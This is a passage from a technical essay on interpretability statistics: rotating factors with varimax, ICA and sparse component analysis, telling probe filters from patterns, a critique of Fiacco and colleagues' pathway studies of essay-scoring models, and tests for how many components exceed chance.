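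Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that this conclusion depends on the normal distribution. They cite James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables have a rotation-invariant joint distribution only if they are normal. For independent factors with any other distribution, rotation changes the shape of the cloud, and the shape contains information that the covariance matrix lacks. Pierre Comon made the corresponding argument for ICA in 1994, proving that independent sources are identifiable, apart from their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is normal.

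Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to the scores of the principal components, and separately to their loadings. Their argument relies on kurtosis, which is a variable's average fourth power divided by its squared variance, after subtracting the mean. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. Suppose independent factors have variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and mix them with weights aₖ whose squares add up to 1. The kurtosis of the mixture is

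3 + (κ − 3) Σₖ aₖ⁴.

The sum of fourth powers is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and smaller otherwise. If κ is 9, an equal mixture of two factors has a kurtosis of 6. Varimax on scores of variance 1 maximizes their total kurtosis, so it undoes the mixing. If κ is below 3, however, mixing raises the kurtosis, and varimax selects the mixture instead of the original factors. For example, two independent factors with uniform distributions each have a kurtosis of 1.8, while their equal mixture has a kurtosis of 2.4. ICA algorithms that respond to departures from normality in either direction don't have this problem.

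Sparse activity satisfies the condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable has a kurtosis above 3 if it equals zero more than five sixths of the time, provided it is not always zero and its fourth moment is finite. They use this to explain Thurstone's practice of plotting pairs of factors and looking for "radial streaks", lines of points running outwards from the origin. He wanted a rotation that placed the streaks on the axes. When the points formed a round cloud, he found no placement of the axes convincing.

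Rohe and Zeng found such streaks when they plotted the principal components of a table showing which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. The streaks lay at various angles, and varimax aligned them with the axes. Rohe and Zeng first had to discard 12 of the leading 50 components, each of which mostly reflected a few unusual articles.

### Whether neural activations meet the conditions

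There is good evidence that activations are not normally distributed. Liu and Han report that the ICA components of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base are much further from normal than random directions. Some difference is inevitable because ICA searches for non-normal directions, but with a million rows per layer, chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

High kurtosis can have uninteresting causes, though. A component that equals 1 at the first token of every 128-token text and 0 elsewhere has a kurtosis of 126, so it would pass any test for heavy tails, but it would only indicate position.

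The assumption that factors are independent is more doubtful. *From Directions to Regions* fits factors that are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In the reaching example from the first section, the factors cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated and far from normally distributed, but they are not independent because their squares always add up to 1. If the monkey reaches equally often in every direction, the ring of points looks the same after any rotation, so the two factors together represent direction but neither has a meaning of its own.

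Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, violate the assumption too. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings. The resulting components were uncorrelated, but their squares were not, so a large value in one component gave information about the size of the value in another.

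In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose requiring independence only between groups of factors. They argue that one dimension may be enough to represent an image's contrast, whereas its texture needs several dimensions that depend on each other. Under this requirement, the factors within a group can still be rotated freely, so only the group as a whole has a meaning.

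Varimax also needs enough inputs to recover the rotation. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, prove that for a fixed kurtosis above 3, the number of rows must grow at least as fast as K². More rows are required as the kurtosis gets closer to 3. They assume that the analyst observes the mixed factors without noise. For the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, K² is about 590,000, but the guarantee also involves a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant, so a million tokens may not be enough for a full set of components. The theorem also assumes that rows are independent. Tokens from the same document are not, so a million tokens contain less information than a million independent rows.

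### Sparse component analysis

Neuroscientists have tested a criterion based on sparse activity in several data sets. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, introduced sparse component analysis (SCA) to separate computations that happen at different times. Let X be a table of activity with one row per moment and one column per neuron. SCA chooses scoring weights U and loadings V to minimize

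‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λ₁‖XU‖₁ + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖².

- The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the neurons from the factors. W gives more weight to moments when firing rates are low overall, so that bursts of activity do not dominate.
- The second is the sum of the absolute values of pathway activity, which is smaller when activity is sparse in time.
- The third is a penalty for pathways whose loadings are not orthogonal.

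Suppose that at any moment one of two factors has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, so their absolute values add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both factors always have an absolute value of about 0.71, and the sum rises to about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the original factors.

This fails if the factors overlap too much. If two factors are each active for 100 milliseconds and overlap for τ milliseconds, the total penalty is 200 before the rotation and √2(200 − τ) after it. The rotated factors have the lower penalty once τ exceeds about 59 milliseconds, so SCA then returns one factor for what the two processes have in common and another for how they differ.

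In the main experiment, monkeys held a hand at a central point, saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached, held the new position and returned when they chose. Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to motor cortex activity without labeling these stages. Each of the eight resulting factors was active mainly while the monkeys prepared, moved or held a posture. The PCA factors mixed these stages, although both methods explained almost the same variance and predicted the activity of left-out neurons in a left-out condition equally well.

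To measure the mixing, Zimnik and colleagues also extracted factors separately for each known stage, then tried to reconstruct each SCA or PCA factor from the factors of a single stage. The average R² was 0.93 for SCA, 0.79 for PCA and 0.72 for randomly rotated PCA, so PCA separated the stages hardly better than a random rotation.

Ordinary factor analysis and sparse PCA, which penalizes loadings, also mixed the stages. ICA and varimax applied to PCA scores separated them fairly well. The methods that succeeded all favour sparse activity, at least indirectly.

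The other data sets gave similar results:

- As monkeys pedalled with one or both arms, SCA separated left-arm from right-arm factors, and both sets were active when the arms moved together.
- In eight mating worms, with 49 to 54 identified neurons each, the average correlation between a factor and its closest behaviour was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA.
- In an artificial recurrent network that performs fifteen simple tasks, most units took part in many stages of many tasks. SCA found factors that tracked the relevant stimulus, the eventual decision and the timing of the response.

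The reaching task gives SCA an advantage, because SCA favours factors that are active at different times and success is measured by how well the factors separate the task's successive stages. However, when Zimnik and colleagues analysed only the waiting period, which has no known stages, SCA factors were no more concentrated in one part of it than PCA factors. Without the orthogonality penalty, and with too many factors, SCA also split outward and return reaches into largely separate factors, even though other analyses showed that the two kinds of movement share much of their activity.

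### Testing a rotation on new data

Some people see rotation as arbitrary relabelling because all rotations describe the same subspace, and an analyst who tries several may keep the one that is easiest to name. Predicting left-out neurons does not help with the choice, since SCA and PCA did this equally well. Li and colleagues found the same in a simulation of 20 neurons driven by two independent groups of three factors. All their models reconstructed the activity about equally well, with an R² of about 0.85, but the model with independent groups recovered the true factors best.

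In the opposing view, a criterion such as sparse activity is a hypothesis about the network, with consequences beyond the covariance matrix. The analyst can check whether the streaks still lie on the axes for new inputs, or whether single factors match something measured separately, using a random rotation of the same factors as a baseline. Getting the same pathways from new inputs is weaker evidence, since varimax would return the same wrong pairs every time in the example with text length. Disagreement is more informative, as when sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features.

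de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a test of this kind on the neurons' own axes in 12 language models. For each unit in another model, they found the neuron with the highest correlation on some sentences and measured the correlation again on others. They then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the axes, which preserves all distances between sentences. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. When they matched neurons to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. A rotation optimized for the match did better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

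Varimax on loadings, like any penalty on loadings, assumes that the number of neurons in a pathway is meaningful. It would not be if a language model's coordinates were arbitrary. The results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that they are not arbitrary, but the effect is small enough that sparse activity may be a better criterion for these models, because it does not depend on which axes the researcher recorded.

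Some results are safe to report even if no test favours a particular rotation, because they are the same for all rotations. These include each neuron's communality and how well all K factors together predict a property of the input in a linear model.

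## Naming pathways with probes and known features

Factor analysis gives each pathway a loading for each neuron and an activity value for each input, but no name. An analyst can use either the loadings or the activity values to work out what the pathway represents. To use the loadings, the analyst trains a probe to detect a known property, such as capital letters, and compares the probe's weights with the pathway's loadings across neurons. To use the activity values, the analyst correlates them with the property across inputs. Fiacco and colleagues matched pathways to labelled properties by their loadings in 2019 and by their activity in 2023.

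Loadings and probe weights measure different things, although both give one number per neuron. A loading describes how a neuron's activity changes when the pathway becomes more active, while a probe weight describes how the probe uses that neuron's activity to predict the property.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two measurement channels, which could just as well be two neurons. Neuron 1 carries a signal s plus a disturbance d, and neuron 2 carries the disturbance alone:

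x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

In a brain recording, d might be the heartbeat. In a language model, it could be anything else that affects both neurons, such as a word's position in the sentence. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because raising s by one unit raises neuron 1 by one unit and leaves neuron 2 unchanged.

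The filter gives the two neurons weights of equal size, although neuron 2 contains no signal. Neuron 2 is useful because it shows how much of neuron 1's activity to discount. Haufe and colleagues point out that nonzero weights on both channels imply only that at least one of them contains the signal.

A linear classifier can even give more weight to a neuron whose mean activation is the same in both classes than to one whose mean differs. In another of their examples, the mean activations are (1.5, 0) in one class of inputs and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each class, neuron 1 has variance 1.02, neuron 2 has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier gives neuron 2 twice the weight of neuron 1. Within a class, neuron 2 tends to be high when neuron 1 is low, so adding it cancels some of the variation unrelated to the class. The correlation with the class is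 0.83 for neuron 1 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

Haufe and colleagues, writing for neuroscientists, give the extreme case of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue unrelated to the brain function in question and miss the tissue responsible for it.

### Converting a filter to a pattern

To find the pattern that belongs to a filter w, an analyst can work backwards from its output.

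1. Centre the activations and compute the filter's output on every input, ŝ = wᵀx.
2. Regress each neuron on this output. The slope for neuron j is Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).
3. Collect the slopes in one list. Because Cov(x, ŝ) equals Cov(x)w, the pattern is p = Cov(x)w / Var(ŝ).

When several filters form the columns of a matrix W, their pattern matrix is P = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹, where ŝ contains the filters' outputs. Haufe and colleagues prove that only this pattern matrix leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with those outputs.

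If the signal and the disturbance in the two-neuron example are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). In the example with two classes, the overall covariance matrix has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which again correctly leaves out neuron 2.

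In a factor model, the loadings are patterns and the scoring weights are filters. For the three neurons with loadings 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the regression weights were 0.80, 0.16 and 0.06, and multiplying these weights by the neurons' correlation matrix gives back the loadings. To compare a probe with factor loadings, an analyst should therefore use the probe's pattern.

For a yes-or-no property, the pattern can be computed without training a probe. A least-squares probe has weights Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, t), where x is the activation vector and t is the label. Multiplying these weights by Cov(x) gives the pattern Cov(x, t). When the label has two values, this pattern is proportional to the difference between the mean activations on inputs with the property and those on inputs without it. A logistic probe usually gives a similar but not identical pattern.

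If the neurons are standardized and uncorrelated with each other, the filter and the pattern are proportional, so the filter's weights can be used in place of the pattern. But neurons in a pathway are correlated by definition, so the filter has to be converted to a pattern. The conversion doesn't correct a poor filter, because the pattern is only as good as the assumptions behind the filter (Haufe et al.).

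### Patterns in deep networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to image-classification networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. Researchers often represent a concept by a concept activation vector, which points from the activations of images without the concept to those of images with it. They usually use the weights of a linear classifier as this vector. Pahde and colleagues replaced those weights with the pattern, which is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

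To check whether the pattern or the classifier's weights gave the more accurate direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, or changing one body part of a computer-generated bird. They took the true direction for each pair to be the activations with the concept minus the activations without it. The pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, VGG16, on all three data sets. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favors the pattern, because the true direction is itself a difference in activations, but it is the relevant one for anyone who wants to know how the neurons respond when the concept appears.

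Using a filter as the direction can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what a network depends on. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that ignored a concept completely. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept was correctly zero when measured along the pattern, but positive or negative when measured along the filter, depending on the angle of the disturbance.

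The gap between filters and patterns is large in language models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations recorded while two models reasoned step by step. The probes predicted whether copying an activation vector into another run, in which the model had to answer immediately, would lead to the right answer. On average, a vector that led to the right answer scored higher than one that did not in 84 percent of comparisons for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 80 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet the median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its own pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are orthogonal.) The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference in means, with a cosine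 similarity of 0.99.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three language models, ranging from a classifier's direction corrected for covariance to the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the property best was not the one that changed the model's output most when added to the activations. The directions that changed the output more lay nearer the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the range had an effect 27 to 56 percent stronger than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

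Some researchers now use both quantities for different purposes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, interprets the difference-in-means direction and corrects it for covariance only when measuring accuracy.

Probe weights are also less reproducible than differences in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fits directions to separate halves of the same data and measures their agreement. In one model, the agreement on English text was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for probe weights, and on Hausa text it was 0.71 and 0.30. The size of the gap depends partly on the probe's settings, but we should generally expect one because a probe has to account for the covariances between all the neurons, which are hard to estimate when neurons outnumber inputs. A difference in means requires only two averages per neuron.

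### What the 2019 rank correlations can show

In the 2019 study, the best rank correlations between probe weights and loadings were all below 0.3. Fiacco and colleagues took a high correlation to mean that the neurons in a pathway perform the probe's task. They took these low correlations to mean that the networks' subprocesses did not correspond strongly to the labelled properties.

A low value would not justify that conclusion if the loadings came from factor analysis. A pathway that tracked the property perfectly would have the property's pattern as its loadings, and these can rank the neurons in any order relative to the probe's weights. In the two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, the pattern ranks neuron 1 first and the filter ranks neuron 2 first, so ρ would be −1.

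The 2019 loadings came from PCA, which makes the comparison fairer. A principal component's loadings are proportional to its scoring weights, so they are both a filter and a pattern. If a probe's weights were exactly proportional to the loadings, the probe's output would be the pathway's activity, apart from scale, and the pathway would predict the property as well as the probe does. When the match is not exact, the comparison favours some pathways over others.

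Component scores are uncorrelated, so we can calculate a least-squares probe one component at a time. If component k has variance ℓₖ and correlation rₖ with the property, its eigenvector enters the probe's weights in proportion to rₖ/√ℓₖ and the pattern in proportion to rₖ√ℓₖ. The weights therefore exaggerate low-variance components, while the pattern exaggerates high-variance ones. The table shows the weights and pattern for the signal and disturbance with variances of 1 and 4.

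| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 8.53 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Cosine with the filter | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Cosine with the pattern | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Component 2 is nearly the same as the signal. The filter identifies it correctly, while the pattern is slightly more similar to component 1. But the filter can also be wrong. Suppose a property has a correlation of 0.6 with a component of variance 100, and 0.1 with a component of variance 1. The two components then contribute to the probe's weights in the ratio 0.06 to 0.10, so the weights look more like the low-variance component, although the property is much more closely related to the high-variance one.

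This exaggeration of low-variance components could help explain why the pathways that best matched the surface-feature probes in the 2019 entity recognizers mostly accounted for little variance. It can't be the whole explanation, since all the best matches in the BiLSTM encoder were among the first 33 of 175 pathways. Fiacco and colleagues also trained the probes as logistic regressions in scikit-learn, which penalizes large weights by default, and this limits the exaggeration.

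Dropped components can lower ρ further. Suppose an analyst keeps 15 components, each with variance 5 and a correlation of 0.2 with the property, and drops 250 components, each with variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.02. The kept components hold 75 percent of the variance and together explain 60 percent of the property, while the dropped ones explain 10 percent. But the dropped components make up 89 percent of the squared length of the probe's weights, and no pathway has a cosine above 0.08 with those weights. The pathways can therefore jointly explain most of the property even when each one matches the probe poorly.

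Differences in scale between neurons have a similar effect. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 divides its weight in an unpenalized probe by 10 but tends to raise its PCA loadings. Pahde and colleagues show the effect on the filter in a simulation with a factor of 1,000. Scale differences alone can make the two rankings disagree unless the analyst standardizes the neurons first.

A high but imperfect match between a probe's weights and a component doesn't show that the probe's output tracks that pathway. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.9, the component has variance 1, and the rest of the probe's weight vector lies along a second component with variance 100. Most of the variation in the probe's output then comes from the second component, and the output's correlation with the first pathway's activity is only 0.20.

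The 2019 values therefore do not show that the networks lacked pathways for the labelled properties, and the highest values do not identify such a pathway. Correlating each pathway's activity with the labels would have been simpler and gives rₖ directly. Fiacco and colleagues had a label for every input and mention that task knowledge could be correlated with activity, but the only such correlations they report are with the class of each sentence pair and with disagreement between networks.

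### Pathways in essay-scoring models

In the 2023 study, Fiacco and colleagues compared activity directly with known features. They studied four models that score student essays, one each for organization, main idea, support and language. Each model was a Longformer, a transformer designed for long texts, that they had trained to predict scores between 0 and 4. They aimed to recover each model's implicit rubric, the features that determine the score it gives.

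The essays came from a collection of more than 50,000 written for 95 prompts. For each trait, Fiacco and colleagues used 77 prompts for training and 18 for evaluation. Longer essays tended to score higher, and schools in districts with mostly Black enrolment were under-represented among essays with the top score. To reduce both imbalances, they sampled fewer essays from the over-represented groups. They also added about 800 off-topic essays with a score of zero. On the evaluation prompts, the models' agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models' scores still correlated with word count, at 0.44 to 0.55.

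The procedure compared two models at a time.

1. Run both models on essays whose prompts neither had seen in training, and record each model's activations at one position, the token used for classification.
2. Apply ICA to each model's activation matrix, with as many components as PCA needs to explain 95 percent of the variance.
3. Put the two tables of component activity side by side, with one row per essay, and apply ICA again. Fiacco and colleagues call the resulting components functional groups. A group is shared if components from both models load highly on it.
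4. Apply ICA to the known features of the essays, separately for each type of feature, to get feature groups.
5. Correlate the activity of each functional group with the models' predictions, their errors and the differences between them, and with every feature group.

They replaced PCA with ICA because PCA doesn't guarantee independent components. If two features are correlated, a pathway that responds to one will also correlate with the other. They hoped that independent components on both sides would make the matches easier to interpret.

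A functional group counted as important if its correlation with the predictions, errors or differences was above 0.2 in absolute value, and as aligned if its correlation with at least one feature group passed the same threshold. The table gives the number of functional groups that were both important and aligned.

| Models compared | Essays | Important and aligned | First model only | Second model only | Shared |
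|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization, main idea | 407 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Organization, language | 275 | 29 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Organization, support | 144 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Language, main idea | 341 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Language, support | 72 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Support, main idea | 260 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

In total, 82 of the 134 groups were shared. The organization model had 32 groups of its own across its three comparisons, while the models compared with it had only one. Fiacco and colleagues suggest that organization is a more complex trait that requires a model to learn more features. Components of two models in a shared group rise and fall on the same essays, but they could still perform different functions that both depend on, say, essay length.

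The threshold of 0.2 is lenient, because a correlation of that size means one variable explains 4 percent of the variance in the other. With so many pairs to test, some would pass by chance. One of the published examples is also circular. Functional group 46 had a correlation of −0.39 with the difference between the language and main idea models' predictions. The feature group it aligned with, at −0.43, consisted of the two models' errors and the difference between them, so the match doesn't show what in the essays the pathway responds to.

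A pathway can correlate strongly with a feature but only weakly with the model's output. For example, functional group 56 had a correlation of 0.75 with a group of essay statistics, such as the number of sentences and the variation in their length. Its correlation with the main idea model's predictions was −0.13, too weak to meet the threshold, though it may have qualified through errors or differences. All four models had groups that aligned with essay statistics, most noticeably with the number of paragraphs.

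### Rhetorical structure and word choice

Fiacco and colleagues expected the organization model to depend on how an essay's ideas relate to each other. They represented these relations with features from rhetorical structure theory, which divides a text into a tree of clauses and labels the relations between them, such as contrast, evidence or background. They expected word choice to matter more for the language model, and represented it with word lists, some compiled by an algorithm and others by hand. The next table gives each type's percentage of the feature groups that aligned with a model.

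| Type of feature | Organization | Main idea | Support | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical structure | 41 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| Word lists | 13 | 21 | 19 | 26 |
| Demographics and prompts | 21 | 23 | 13 | 19 |

As expected, the organization model had the largest share of rhetorical features (41 percent), and the language model had the largest share of word lists (26 percent). This pattern appeared despite errors in the rhetorical features, which came from a parser that performs poorly on student writing.

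The differences are small. Between 24 and 39 feature groups aligned in each comparison involving the organization model, so its lead of five percentage points over the support model corresponds to one or two groups per comparison. Fiacco and colleagues also do not report what share of the feature groups were rhetorical. If 40 percent of the groups available for matching were rhetorical, random matching would produce about the same result as the organization model's 41 percent. The gap between the organization model (41 percent) and the main idea model (23 percent) is better evidence, because broadly similar sets of features were available to both.

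### Demographic pathways that were probably prompts

Some of the known features described the student's school: the share of pupils in a subsidized lunch programme, the number of students, the student–teacher ratio and the ethnic make-up. Fiacco and colleagues used these as rough indicators of the student's background to check whether the models were fair. The researchers were concerned because many pathways aligned with feature groups containing demographic features.

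Certain schools were the only source of essays on certain prompts, so a pathway that responds to an essay's topic would also correlate with the demographics of the school that used the prompt. Many of the pathways that correlated with demographics therefore probably represented topics. Many of the feature groups with demographic features also included prompts, and the essays that scored high on those groups fitted this explanation. The results combine demographic and prompt features in one column because the two could not be separated.

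This effect can be larger than it seems. Suppose a pathway responds only to a prompt, with a correlation of 0.6, and the prompt has a correlation of 0.8 with the share of pupils in the lunch programme. If nothing else connects the pathway to that share, their correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, well above the threshold of 0.2. Any feature whose correlation with the prompt is above 0.33 would also pass.

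The usual remedy is to look for a correlation among essays on the same prompt. In this example it would be zero, because the prompt accounts for the whole relationship. But if only one school used a prompt, all the essays on it have the same school demographics, so no correlation can be computed. For those prompts, the data can't distinguish a pathway for topic from one for demographics. Topic is the more plausible explanation because it directly affects the words the model reads, whereas the model isn't given any information about the school. Still, writing can reflect a student's background, and one of the word lists consisted of words specific to African American Vernacular English. Researchers would need essays on the same prompt from different schools to settle the question.

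ICA on the features does not solve this problem. Features that always occur together end up in the same feature group, as prompts and demographics did. And because Fiacco and colleagues ran ICA separately on each type of feature, groups from different types could still be correlated.

Using patterns in place of filters doesn't help with confounding either, because a difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of inputs. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in a collection of celebrity photographs, where the concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" have similar directions because both often appear in pictures of men. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for a necktie and 0 otherwise, and that neckties appear in 40 percent of the pictures with beards and 10 percent of the others. The neuron's entry in the pattern for "beard" is then 0.3, even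 though the neuron does not respond to beards.

### The claim of independence

The 2023 study also gives a formal justification for matching components to features. It states that any two functional components fᵢ and fₖ are independent given X and Y, where X is the set of inputs to the network and Y is the set of its predictions:

fᵢ ⊥⊥ fₖ | X, Y.

If the claim means that the components are independent given the input, it is true but trivial. The input normally determines a trained network's activations, so given the input, every component is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The same is true of two principal components, two neurons that are perfectly correlated across essays, or even a neuron and itself. Conditioning on Y as well changes nothing, because the input already determines the prediction. The claim therefore gives no reason to prefer ICA to PCA.

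Conditioning on the prediction alone would make the claim substantive but often false. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two pathways' activities, which are independent across essays. Among essays with a predicted score of 3, the two activities must add up to 3, so they are perfectly negatively correlated.

Components would be easier to name if they were independent across inputs, meaning that one component's activity on a randomly chosen essay gives no information about another's. ICA searches for the components that come closest to this, but it can't make them independent if the network's activity doesn't consist of independent sources.

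The study also claims that, given enough components, any latent variable common to the network and the feature groups will appear as a component approximately proportional to a feature group. Besides independence, this requires the variable to be a single source in both the network and the features, and each ICA to recover it. If the network represents essay length and vocabulary separately, but the feature analysis combines them into one group, no single component will be proportional to that group.

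One way to test whether the components are independent is to check on new essays whether extreme values of one tend to coincide with extreme values of another, which can happen even if their correlation is zero. With only 72 to 407 essays per comparison, this check would detect only strong dependence.

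## How many pathways there are, and whether they exceed chance

PCA returns components for any activation matrix, even one whose neurons vary independently. Before naming pathways, an analyst has to choose the number of components to keep (K) and check that they explain more variance than components from independent neurons would by chance.

### A fixed share of the variance

Fiacco and colleagues chose K in both of their studies so that the factors explained a fixed share of the variance, about 75 percent in 2019 and 95 percent in 2023.

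The number of components depends heavily on the number of inputs. Each essay-scoring model appears in three comparisons, each with a different set of essays. The table shows the number of components for each model, with the number of essays in brackets.

| Model | Largest set | Middle set | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 119 (407) | 96 (275) | 66 (144) |
| Language | 78 (341) | 66 (275) | 34 (72) |
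| Main idea | 55 (407) | 55 (341) | 49 (260) |
| Support | 45 (260) | 36 (144) | 28 (72) |

The organization model has the same weights in all three columns, so it did not lose 53 functions between the first and the last. The sets also covered different prompts, and less variety may explain part of the drop. But the count would fall even for neurons with no shared activity. To reach 95 percent, 768 independent neurons would need about 310 components with 407 essays, 225 with 275 essays and 125 with 144. (768 is the width of a layer in the smaller standard Longformer. The study mentions "thousands of activations" but gives no exact number.)

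Fiacco and colleagues acknowledge that fewer essays give fewer components, but point out that the organization model still has the most. It has more than the language model in each comparison where both read the same essays: 119 components against 55, 96 against 66, and 66 against 36. Counts from different comparisons mean little side by side because the number of essays differs. For example, the language model on 275 essays has as many components as the organization model on 144. Even on the same essays, a higher count may reflect more variance unique to single neurons rather than more functions.

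### What unrelated neurons produce

Suppose N neurons are independent and each has variance 1. Their true covariance matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. In a sample of M inputs, however, some neurons correlate by chance, and PCA finds the combinations that make the most of these correlations. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the resulting spread of eigenvalues in 1967. When N and M are both large, the largest eigenvalue is close to

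(1 + √(N/M))².

For 768 neurons and 407 inputs, this limit is (1 + 1.37)², or about 5.6. For 72 inputs, it is about 18, so a component can have 18 times the variance of a single neuron even when the neurons share nothing. The limit is quite sharp. For normally distributed noise, a formula quoted in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) implies that the largest eigenvalue typically varies by less than 0.1 with 407 inputs and by about 0.3 with 72.

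Kaiser's 1960 rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component has more variance than one standardized neuron. The rule would keep about 265 components for 768 unrelated neurons and 407 inputs.

Random-matrix theory also shows how strong a real pathway must be to stand out from noise. If each of N neurons has an unshared variance of 1 and activity is recorded on M inputs, the pathway's squared loadings must add up to more than √(N/M). With 768 neurons and 72 inputs, the threshold is 3.3, so PCA can't separate a pathway of 36 neurons with loadings of 0.3 from noise (36 × 0.09 = 3.2). Even above the threshold, the estimated loadings may be inaccurate. The next table shows this for a pathway of 20 of the 768 neurons with loadings of 0.5, whose squares add up to 5.

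| Inputs | Largest eigenvalue from noise | Eigenvalue of the pathway | Cosine between estimated and true loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 0.43 |
| 407 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.99 |

With 72 inputs, the pathway barely exceeds the noise, and a list of its top neurons would be mostly wrong.

### Parallel analysis

Real neurons have different variances and distributions, so an analyst may prefer to measure the noise level from the data. The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis for this in 1965. His version simulated independent data with the same variances as the original. The version most people now use, which Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu published in 1992, shuffles the data instead:

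1. Compute the singular values of the centred activation matrix.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every neuron keeps its own set of activations but they no longer line up with those of other neurons.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat with new shuffles.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of the first singular values from the shuffled matrices.
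5. Compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles and the requirement to exceed all of them, the first component of pure noise passes one time in 20.

Dobriban (2017) proved in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that, under certain conditions, the permutation method selects the factors that are clearly above the noise. Shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged, but it breaks up the pattern that a factor creates across neurons into something like weak noise. The proof requires each factor to load on more than a few neurons, and the number of neurons N to be comparable to the number of tokens M or larger. It therefore does not cover a million tokens and 768 neurons, and in simulations with relatively few neurons the method did not always work.

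A very strong factor also causes parallel analysis to miss weaker ones, a problem Dobriban calls shadowing. Suppose one factor explains 75 percent of the variance of each of 768 standardized neurons, recorded on 407 inputs. The shuffled columns still have variance 1, which puts the threshold for the second factor at about 5.6. But the remaining activity has a variance of only 0.25 per neuron, so if it were noise, its eigenvalues would reach about 0.25 × 5.6 = 1.4. Parallel analysis therefore misses every factor with an eigenvalue between 1.4 and 5.6. This problem is likely in transformers with very large activations, where one component can hold over 90 percent of the variance.

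Dobriban and Owen correct this by subtracting the first factor from the data before testing the second. This lowers the threshold, which can let in another factor, and subtracting that factor lowers the threshold again. On genetic data, they judged that both the original method and this correction kept too many factors, and that a stricter version was more accurate but conservative. They also replace the shuffles with a calculated noise limit, so the result is the same every time.

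Parallel analysis has a good record despite these problems. Dobriban and Owen cite a 1986 comparison of five methods that found it consistently accurate. When it was wrong, it chose too many factors about 65 percent of the time.

### Cross-validated likelihood

For a factor model with uniquenesses, an analyst can also choose K by how well the model predicts new inputs. The procedure is to fit the model for several values of K on, say, four fifths of the inputs, and then calculate the log-likelihood of each remaining input,

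−½ [N ln(2π) + ln det Σ + (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)], where Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

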